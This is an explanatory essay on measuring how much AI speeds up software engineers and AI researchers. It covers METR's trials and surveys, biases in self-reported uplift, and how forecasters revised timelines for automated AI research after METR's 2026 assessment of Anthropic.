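Withholding tasks lowers the estimate only if programmers can tell where AI helps most, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that they can. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, checked this with METR's published data. AI reduced task time by about 6% overall, by 12% on tasks where programmers had expected to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. This suggests that programmers could predict to some extent where AI would help most. However, TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it gave a larger difference, and didn't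 estimate the uncertainty.

TFD then assumed that half the tasks and half the programmers were missing, and that the missing ones had savings near the top of those in the data. This raised the saving to about 20%. TFD offers this figure as a rough illustration, not a best guess. It could be much too low, because the withheld tasks may be unlike any that programmers submitted. For example, if programmers submitted nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 6%, and withheld one that AI shortens from 20 hours to 2, AI would cut the total time for all ten from 38 hours to about 19, a saving of 50%.

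The size of that saving also depends on how we average across tasks. In its first trial, METR estimated the effect on the logarithm of time, which gives a short task as much weight as a long one. The saving on the same ten tasks is only about 25% by that method. The 25% figure is the right one for forecasting the effect on a typical task, but forecasting a company's wage bill requires the earlier figure.

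### Speed and value

AI also changes which tasks people choose to do. In a note on this problem, METR (2026) distinguishes the uplift on *old tasks*, the mix of work people would do without AI, from the uplift on *new tasks*, the mix they choose when they have it. Let $x_j$ and $x'_j$ be the number of tasks of type $j$ in the old and new mixes, and let $t_j$ and $t'_j$ be the hours that each takes without and with AI. METR then defines

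$$\text{uplift on old tasks}=\frac{\sum_j t_jx_j}{\sum_j t'_jx_j}, \qquad \text{uplift on new tasks}=\frac{\sum_j t_jx'_j}{\sum_j t'_jx'_j}$$

*Uplift in value* is the value of the new work divided by the value of the old work, for the same amount of working time.

In one of METR's examples, an engineer divides an eight-hour day between writing documents, which take an hour each, and making code changes, which take five hours each without AI and one hour with it. The value of the day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes, so the engineer does best by spending four hours on each task, with or without AI. The engineer produces 4 documents and 0.8 code changes without AI, and 4 of each with it.

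| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 8 hours ÷ 4.8 hours | 1.67 |
| Value | √(4 × 4) ÷ √(4 × 0.8) | 2.24 |
| New tasks | 24 hours ÷ 8 hours | 3.00 |

All three figures are correct, even though they describe the same engineer on the same day. A forecast that AI would make this engineer "2.2 times as productive" is almost exactly right when productivity is measured by value, too high when it is measured on old tasks, and too low when it is measured on new ones.

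The order of the three figures follows from the engineer's choices, provided that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. With AI, the engineer could have done the old mix 1.67 times over but chose the new mix, so the new work is worth at least 1.67 times as much as the old. Without AI, the engineer had time for only a third of the new mix and preferred the old one, so the new work is worth at most three times as much. Economists use the same argument to limit estimates of how much the cost of living changes when prices change.

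The gap between value and the uplift on new tasks is largest for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. METR calls such work "Cadillac tasks". Kwa gives the example of redoing a project's entire statistical analysis to check one result. If this takes an hour with AI and would have taken a week by hand, the calculated saving is nearly a week, but nobody would have done the work by hand. So Epoch AI treats the time that AI-assisted work would have taken by hand as an upper limit on the time saved. METR (2026) likewise treats time savings estimated from records of coding agents' work as a soft upper limit on uplift.

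The argument fails if people are wrong about where AI helps. Suppose a programmer used to spend every day writing documents. AI doubles the speed of writing documents and does nothing for code, but the programmer believes the opposite and switches entirely to code. The uplift is 2 on the old tasks, which is the supposed lower limit, and 1 on the new tasks, which is the supposed upper limit. The uplift in value is probably below both, because the programmer could have written the same code before and preferred not to.

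Broad categories can also hide a change in tasks. Tamkin and McCrory estimate that the chatbot Claude raises productivity by about 17%, which METR thinks is probably too high. The time savings they used, about 80% per task, came from tasks that people had chosen to give Claude. A translator may give Claude the routine paragraphs and keep the difficult ones, so the 80% need not apply to everything the translator did before. If it did, the estimate would look like a lower limit on value, because it uses a standard list of tasks for each occupation, which describes old work.

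### The survey of technical workers

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and managers, about how AI changed the speed and value of their work. For example, METR asked them how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would need to replace them. The median answers to the three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, while the median for speed was 3 times.

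The increase in speed should be larger than the increase in value if people have moved towards tasks that AI makes quicker, and METR was surprised that the gap wasn't larger. METR had also designed two of the questions about value to give about the same answer, but they did not, so part of the range from 1.4 to 2 comes from error in the questions.

The survey is probably biased in the opposite direction from the second trial, since the programmers in the first trial had overestimated the benefits of AI. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. METR also looked closely at seven people who had put the gain at 10 times or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026),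 some of Anthropic's staff claimed in an informal poll in October to be working up to 12 times as fast, which METR considered very weak evidence.

The first trial provides a rough correction. Its programmers overstated the uplift by a factor of 1.19/0.80, or about 1.5, and the time saved by 39 percentage points. The table applies the correction both ways.

| Median answer in the survey | Uplift after dividing by 1.5 | Uplift after subtracting 39 points |
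|---|---|---|
| Speed, 3 times | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Value, 2 times | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Value, 1.4 times | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Both corrections assume that the bias carried over from the first trial and that it applies to value as well as time. This is a little more plausible because, when METR asked the workers about March 2025, their median answer was 1.3 times, close to what the programmers in the first trial believed at about that time. But people now have more experience with AI, so their bias may have shrunk.

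The workers also forecast a 2.5-times uplift in value by March 2027. METR would like to survey the same people again, which would provide an outcome to compare with their forecast, though that outcome may have the same bias.

### When opposite biases bound the truth

Two measures with opposite biases can put limits on the true figure, as two tests did earlier, if both concern the same quantity, for the same people at the same time, and if we know the direction of each bias. The second trial and the survey don't meet the first condition, because the trial measured time and the survey's figure concerns value. We therefore can't use the new recruits' 4% saving (an uplift of 1.04) and the survey's highest median for value (2) as limits on the uplift in value.

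When engineers withhold tasks from a trial, it understates the uplift on new tasks. The uplift in value is also lower than the uplift on new tasks, so the trial can overstate or understate it. Suppose METR's engineer submits all four documents but only two of the four code changes. The submitted work takes 14 hours without AI and six with it, an uplift of 2.33. This is below the true 3.00 for new tasks but above the true 2.24 for value. If the engineer submits the documents and only one code change, the work takes nine hours without AI and five with it, an uplift of 1.8, which is below both true values.

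The upper limit is sounder than the lower one. If people overstate how much AI speeds them up on new tasks, the median answer of 3 times is a reasonable upper limit for a typical worker in the survey, since their true speedup on those tasks is smaller and their uplift in value is smaller still. A lower limit would need a measure of old tasks, for example from a trial that randomly sampled work people had planned before they had AI.

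The trial also covered different people and dates from the survey. It studied open-source programmers from August 2025, while the survey questions concerned early 2026 and over a third of the respondents were academics or PhD students. The trial's interval for new recruits extends to 9% more time with AI, so even if the trial had measured the right quantity, a cautious lower limit would be 0.92, not 1.04. A forecast that AI would make a typical technical worker's output five times as valuable by March 2026 was very probably too high, but we can't tell from this evidence whether 1.2 or 2 was the better forecast.

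### Newer measurements

Giving everyone the same task removes the problem of withheld tasks. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) did this with 96 Google engineers in *How much does AI impact development speed?* and estimated that AI cut the time they took by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. But the result covers only one task, and AI may help more or less with the rest of an engineer's work.

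METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot published on 30 November in which nobody had to work without AI. Participants spent eight hours speeding up a program that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a newer model from Anthropic. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

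That figure compares two AI models, so converting it to an uplift over no AI requires knowing the uplift from Opus 4.6 on the same task. If that was 1.2, the uplift from Fable 5 would be about 2.2, and if it was 2, about 3.6. The pilot can still settle a forecast of how much faster people work with the newer model than with the older one, which may be more useful to forecast now that few programmers would go back to working without AI.

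Other researchers count completed tasks. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) reports that in three randomised trials with 4,867 programmers, those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. If they worked the same hours as the other programmers, on tasks of the same size, they spent 21% less time on each. The assistants in these trials only suggested code completions, so the result is weak evidence about agents that write whole programs.

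Two larger studies followed code further towards the finished product. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* gives the study's figures for agents. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes a study by researchers at MIT and the Wharton School of over 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. That study's figures in the table are for agents that edit code alongside the programmer. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a project's code.

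| Outcome | Chen and Stratton | MIT and Wharton |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +741% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +65% |
| Finished work | No significant change in completed tasks | +20% in software releases |

In both studies the increase shrinks as the outcome gets closer to what users receive. Chen and Stratton attribute this to people having to check the code. After firms adopted agents, the time from proposing a change to accepting it rose by 49%, and reviewers asked for corrections more often. A forecast that GitHub output would double would look far too low if output were measured in lines of code and far too high if it were measured in releases. Neither study proves that the value of software rose as little as the last row suggests, since one release can be much better than another, and there may be a modest gain even when a result isn't statistically significant.

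Asking what people would give up for AI comes closer to measuring value. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. This implies that six people with agents are worth ten without them, an uplift of about 1.7 (10/6) if output is proportional to the number of people. In METR's survey, the median worker would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. This probably understates the value, because employers receive much of the benefit.

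Nobody in either survey had to make the trade. METR suggests giving respondents a known chance of actually losing AI for a month, so that they have a reason to answer carefully.

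## Forecasting the speed-up of AI research from biased reports

AI companies can use AI to build better AI, so forecasters want to know how much it speeds up their staff's work. Much of the public evidence comes from asking the staff, who probably exaggerate. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project built a forecast partly on such answers, arguing that the exaggeration would do little harm if it stayed constant. Three months later, METR published an assessment of one company, Anthropic, that tested the forecast.

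### The August model

The project's earlier model extrapolated METR's time horizons to forecast when AI would become an Automated Coder, able to replace a company's programmers. Lifland and colleagues saw a serious weakness in this method, because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. In August they also began extrapolating AI companies' revenue and *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up the companies' programmers. They gave coding uplift the most weight.

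The simplest version of the uplift model needs three numbers: the present uplift $u_0$, the uplift $u_1$ at which AI can replace the programmers, and a doubling time $d$. AI's contribution is the uplift minus 1. If that contribution grows exponentially, an Automated Coder arrives after

$$d\,\log_2\frac{u_1-1}{u_0-1}$$

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. AI's contribution therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026, to May 2028. In the full model, the doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more coding tasks, which is probably one reason Kokotajlo's final median was earlier, in November 2027.

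| Inputs | Doublings | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.25 | 21 |
| Present uplift of 1.5 instead of 2 | 5.25 | 26 |
| Present uplift of 4 instead of 2 | 2.66 | 13 |
| Threshold of 32 instead of 20 | 4.95 | 25 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months instead of 5 | 4.25 | 15 |

Halving the estimate of AI's present contribution makes the forecast date one doubling time later. An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait in proportion, so it usually matters more.

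The evidence supported widely different estimates of present uplift. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from METR's second trial, as a rough lower bound, although that trial measured time saved on tasks that open-source programmers chose to submit. At the high end, an Anthropic staff survey in April had a geometric mean of 4. Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 for all AI research work, not just coding.

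Kwa tried to infer the uplift for researchers from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic formula gives an uplift of $8^{0.5}$, or 2.83. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

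By choosing 2 when staff reported 4, Kokotajlo cut AI's contribution from 3 to 1. That discount alone adds eight months to the forecast.

The threshold came from the full model, which gave a median of 32. Kokotajlo lowered it to 20 because the model doesn't account for companies using AI on coding tasks that AI does less efficiently than people.

### Whether a constant exaggeration cancels out

According to the August update, the uplift that Anthropic's staff reported rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. AI's reported contribution (uplift minus 1) therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, a factor of 12, or about one doubling every two months. Lifland and colleagues accepted that staff probably overestimate uplift, but argued that this would matter little unless the bias had grown significantly.

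The argument is correct if staff always multiply AI's contribution by the same number. Write $r$ for the reported uplift, $u$ for the true uplift and $k$ for the exaggeration, so that $r-1=k(u-1)$. Then

$$\frac{r_2-1}{r_1-1}=\frac{k(u_2-1)}{k(u_1-1)}=\frac{u_2-1}{u_1-1}$$

and $k$ disappears. Other kinds of exaggeration don't cancel.

| How staff exaggerate | True uplift at first | True uplift after 7 months | Growth in AI's contribution | Doubling time in months |
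|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1.25 | 4.00 | 12-fold | 2.0 |
| They always triple AI's contribution | 1.08 | 2.00 | 12-fold | 2.0 |
| They multiply it by 1.5 at first and 3 later | 1.17 | 2.00 | 6-fold | 2.7 |
| They always overstate uplift by 20% | 1.04 | 3.33 | 56-fold | 1.2 |

If the exaggeration doubled, the true doubling time was 2.7 months, so the reports made growth look too fast. The bias in the bottom row is constant, as in the second row, but it makes growth look too slow. This is because dividing both reports by 1.2 removes most of the small contribution at the start and less than a quarter of the large one at the end.

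The growth rate depends heavily on that small first contribution. After METR's first productivity trial, the programmers believed AI had given them an uplift of 1.25, but the measured uplift was 0.84. Anthropic's staff also started from 1.25. If the staff were equally wrong, AI's contribution was negative at first, so it has no doubling time.

The exaggeration could easily have grown, because as AI improves, people use it for more work they would never have done without it, which inflates their reported speed. The surveys may also be poor. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size, wording and coarse questions.

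METR's own survey of technical workers implies much slower growth. The median uplift in value was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, so AI's contribution doubled about every seven months. These workers weren't using the same models as Anthropic's staff, so both rates could be right.

The August forecasters adjusted the two-month doubling time because part of the rise came from Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the long-term trend on Anthropic's capability index. They replaced the model's actual date with the date when a model on that trend would have reached the same score. This lengthened the period from seven months to about twelve and a half, and the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then chose a doubling time of 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

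With a doubling time of 5 months, AI's contribution would grow 5.7-fold in twelve and a half months instead of 12-fold. Kokotajlo's choice therefore has the same effect as assuming that the staff's exaggeration roughly doubled over that time. The forecast allowed for a growing bias, even though the argument was that a constant bias cancels.

### Further allowances for model error

Lifland and Halstead also adjusted the model's results for faults they might have missed. Lifland had done the same with the group's 2025 model, which forecast a superhuman coder for December 2028. He had moved that date to 2030, which looked better in August 2026. He moved the new forecast later as well, but by less because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly. He also thought a shortage of training data might slow progress more than the model allowed for.

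Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

Lifland and Halstead expected unknown faults to make the model's dates too early. That was a reasonable lesson from the older model, but an unknown fault can also make a forecast too late. Lifland's earlier success was a single case, and it was judged a success before anyone had built a superhuman coder.

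### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about 15 people and studied internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. They published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's composite index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

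Infobae reports that Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that these unreleased models also made a lasting change in the trend more plausible than a single jump.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the total uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about the difficulty of the test problems gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most fitted the data about as well. The shape of the trend is also debatable. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader redrew METR's graph and found that a jump when Mythos appeared, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fitted the points quite well.

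METR concluded overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Its staff disagreed, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3x or 3x. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but that other causes had mattered more in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

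METR gave little weight to the staff's October claim to be working about 12 times as fast. The figure was an average of emoji votes on Slack and referred to the best internal model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double the figure staff gave a few months earlier for Mythos 5. Voting took almost no thought, and a person who works faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for computers to run it.

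The polls still provide a check on the growth argument. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. If that figure is comparable to October's 12, AI's reported contribution (the multiplier minus 1) rose from 3 to 11 in seven months, doubling every 3.7 months. That is faster than Kokotajlo's doubling time of 5 months and close to the 3.5 he had started from. The comparison is rough, however, because the March poll was about output and the October poll was about speed.

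### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster and so increase the risks.

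Readers can therefore check the index but not most of the reasons for METR's conclusion, including the 80% share. The recorded outcome is largely a judgment based on evidence they can't see. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

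In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than 2" and "about 2" both describe 1.97 fairly, but they would resolve a forecasting question about a doubling in opposite ways. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

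### From a faster researcher to faster progress

In November, Lifland and colleagues took METR's findings to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. A simple calculation gives about the same result. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's effect is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance that the speed-up from AI would reach 1.7 by November. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

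This acceleration is not the same quantity as uplift. Researchers are only one of the inputs to AI progress, so making them twice as fast makes progress less than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling of progress to the uplift it would need:

1. AI improves through better methods and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about METR's figures.
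2. Finding better methods takes both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute stays on its old trend, researchers must speed up by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary uplift is higher still, perhaps 10.

Cotra points out that 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that staff reported, although she thinks the true requirement could be much higher or lower.

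Kokotajlo's August medians imply a coding uplift of only 2.5 by November. Even if all research work sped up that much, the first two steps would give an acceleration of about 1.3 to 1.4. An acceleration of 1.7 would need an uplift of 4 to 6, before allowing for harder ideas. If METR is right and Cotra's assumptions hold, the forecasters discounted the staff's reports too heavily and introduced a new bias.

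Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that such a large uplift is implausible. Tadepalli assumes that a team's output grows only with about the square root of its size. If AI made each researcher 7 times as fast, Anthropic should then prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models, and Tadepalli doubts that the researchers would agree. OpenAI's researchers would have traded away 40% of staff, which by the same calculation implies an uplift of $\sqrt{10/6}$, or 1.3. But the alternative in OpenAI's question was an older AI model, GPT-5.2, so the uplift over having no AI must be higher than 1.3.

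The question's format may also inflate the staff's answers. Tadepalli suspects that someone who says "12 times as productive" would hesitate to say "1,100% more productive".

Greenblatt had made a similar objection in April's debate over the 4-times figure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, if the claim were literally true, Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. Greenblatt thought that very unlikely. Someone who reports being 4 times as fast may mean only on the tasks they give to AI.

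### Forecast bias or measurement bias

As Naam argues, the index could overstate progress because it relies on tasks that are easy to mark, and progress on real research tasks has been slower. The earlier rate of progress may also have been unusually low. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's suggestions that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the recorded acceleration only makes up for that error.

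METR also gave reasons it might be understating the acceleration. Some growth rates had increased recently, so an average since October 2025 could be lower than the current rate. Automating more research tasks could speed up progress further, and gains on the index have sometimes understated AI's growing effect in the real world.

Even a correct measurement of the acceleration wouldn't show that AI caused it. Epoch AI found that benchmark scores began rising two to three times as fast when companies introduced *reasoning models*, which work through a problem before answering. That change in method could have sped up progress without AI doing any of the research. One of the four measures Epoch AI examined showed no acceleration.

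Compute for experiments is another possible cause. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but Tadepalli points out that it didn't rule out faster growth in the compute used to test ideas. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it. In a model of Greenblatt's that Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to

$$(\text{labour})^{0.55}\times(\text{compute for experiments})^{0.45}$$

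In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli concludes that AI's own share of the acceleration is below 50%. Doubling the compute would raise software progress by a factor of 1.37 and, by Tadepalli's estimate, overall progress by a factor of 1.24, with no increase in uplift. Anthropic's spending on experiments isn't public, so the argument relies on what the company would sensibly do rather than on measurements of what it did.

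The size of the miss therefore depends on two doubtful numbers, the total acceleration and AI's share of it.

| Total acceleration | Effect of AI if its share is 80% | Effect of AI if its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3.0 | 2.60 | 2.00 |

Greenblatt's forecast of 1.15 to 1.3 was right if the acceleration was 1.4 and the share was 50%, but far too low if METR's central figures are correct.

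A forecaster who takes both the forecast and the record seriously should combine them. Suppose METR would report a figure this high 80% of the time if AI's effect really were 1.7 or more, and 10% of the time if it weren't (both numbers are invented). Someone who started with a 4% chance should raise it to

$$\frac{0.04\times0.8}{0.04\times0.8+0.96\times0.1}=25\%$$

Even then, the surprising report would probably be wrong. But the 4% came from a model that its builders knew could be faulty. Someone who started at 20% to allow for that would end at 67%.

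Forecast bias is probably part of the explanation. thezvi reports that METR's staff hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, but after seeing the redacted evidence as well as the index, most of them concluded that progress had about doubled. Measurement bias could account for much of the rest, since the range of 1.1 to 2.9 includes accelerations that wouldn't have surprised the forecasters. The public evidence doesn't show how much each bias contributed to the miss. And because this is one miss about one company, even perfect evidence about it couldn't show that the forecasters are usually too cautious.

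The same forecasters had recently seemed wrong in the opposite direction. The blog Second Thoughts points out that in their first grading of *AI 2027*, they estimated uplift at only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. By November they thought AI's effect on research was ahead of the scenario. Real growth in uplift could explain part of the reversal, but so could the change of measure, since the first figure was the forecasters' own estimate and the second came from METR's.

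### The November revision

On 10 November Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts to earlier dates. They focused on a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. *Quickly, There’s No Time*, by thezvi, puts Lifland's previous median at about 2030. Now the whole group thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

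They used several methods, some of which depended much more on METR's estimate than others.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend recent growth in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations that match an acceleration of 1.7 | February 2027 |

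The method based on staff reports gave the latest date, even though Lifland and colleagues warned that those reports might be too optimistic. They got the earliest date by keeping the August model's settings and discarding every simulated future in which AI's effect in November 2026 didn't match 1.7. When they also required an effect of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because the remaining simulations had slower growth.

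Discarding simulations this way treats 1.7 as a known fact. If AI's true effect was 1.3, the method discards accurate simulations while keeping inaccurate ones. A fairer version would weight each simulation by the chance that METR would have reported what it did if that simulation were true. Simulations with an effect of 1.3 would then count for less than those with 1.7, but they wouldn't be discarded. The final forecasts were later than February, so this result wasn't taken at face value.

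They also looked for the fault in the August model but reached no strong conclusions. They weren't sure they had fixed it, and for the time being they were mostly correcting the model's results to fit one new measurement.

Other forecasters disagreed about how far to revise their forecasts. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, agreed with the direction of the revision but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli thought people were revising too quickly. In Tadepalli's view, METR's findings concern the automation of AI research and are no evidence about whether the resulting AI would soon surpass experts in other fields, where data may be harder to collect.

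Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also separates these questions, revising strongly towards early automation of AI research but less towards runaway progress afterwards. A twofold speed-up without a shortage of compute for experiments is evidence against the strictest limits, but a shortage could still slow research later. Davidson also notes that anyone who thinks AI contributed little to the acceleration still has to explain why the other research inputs produced so much more progress than expected.
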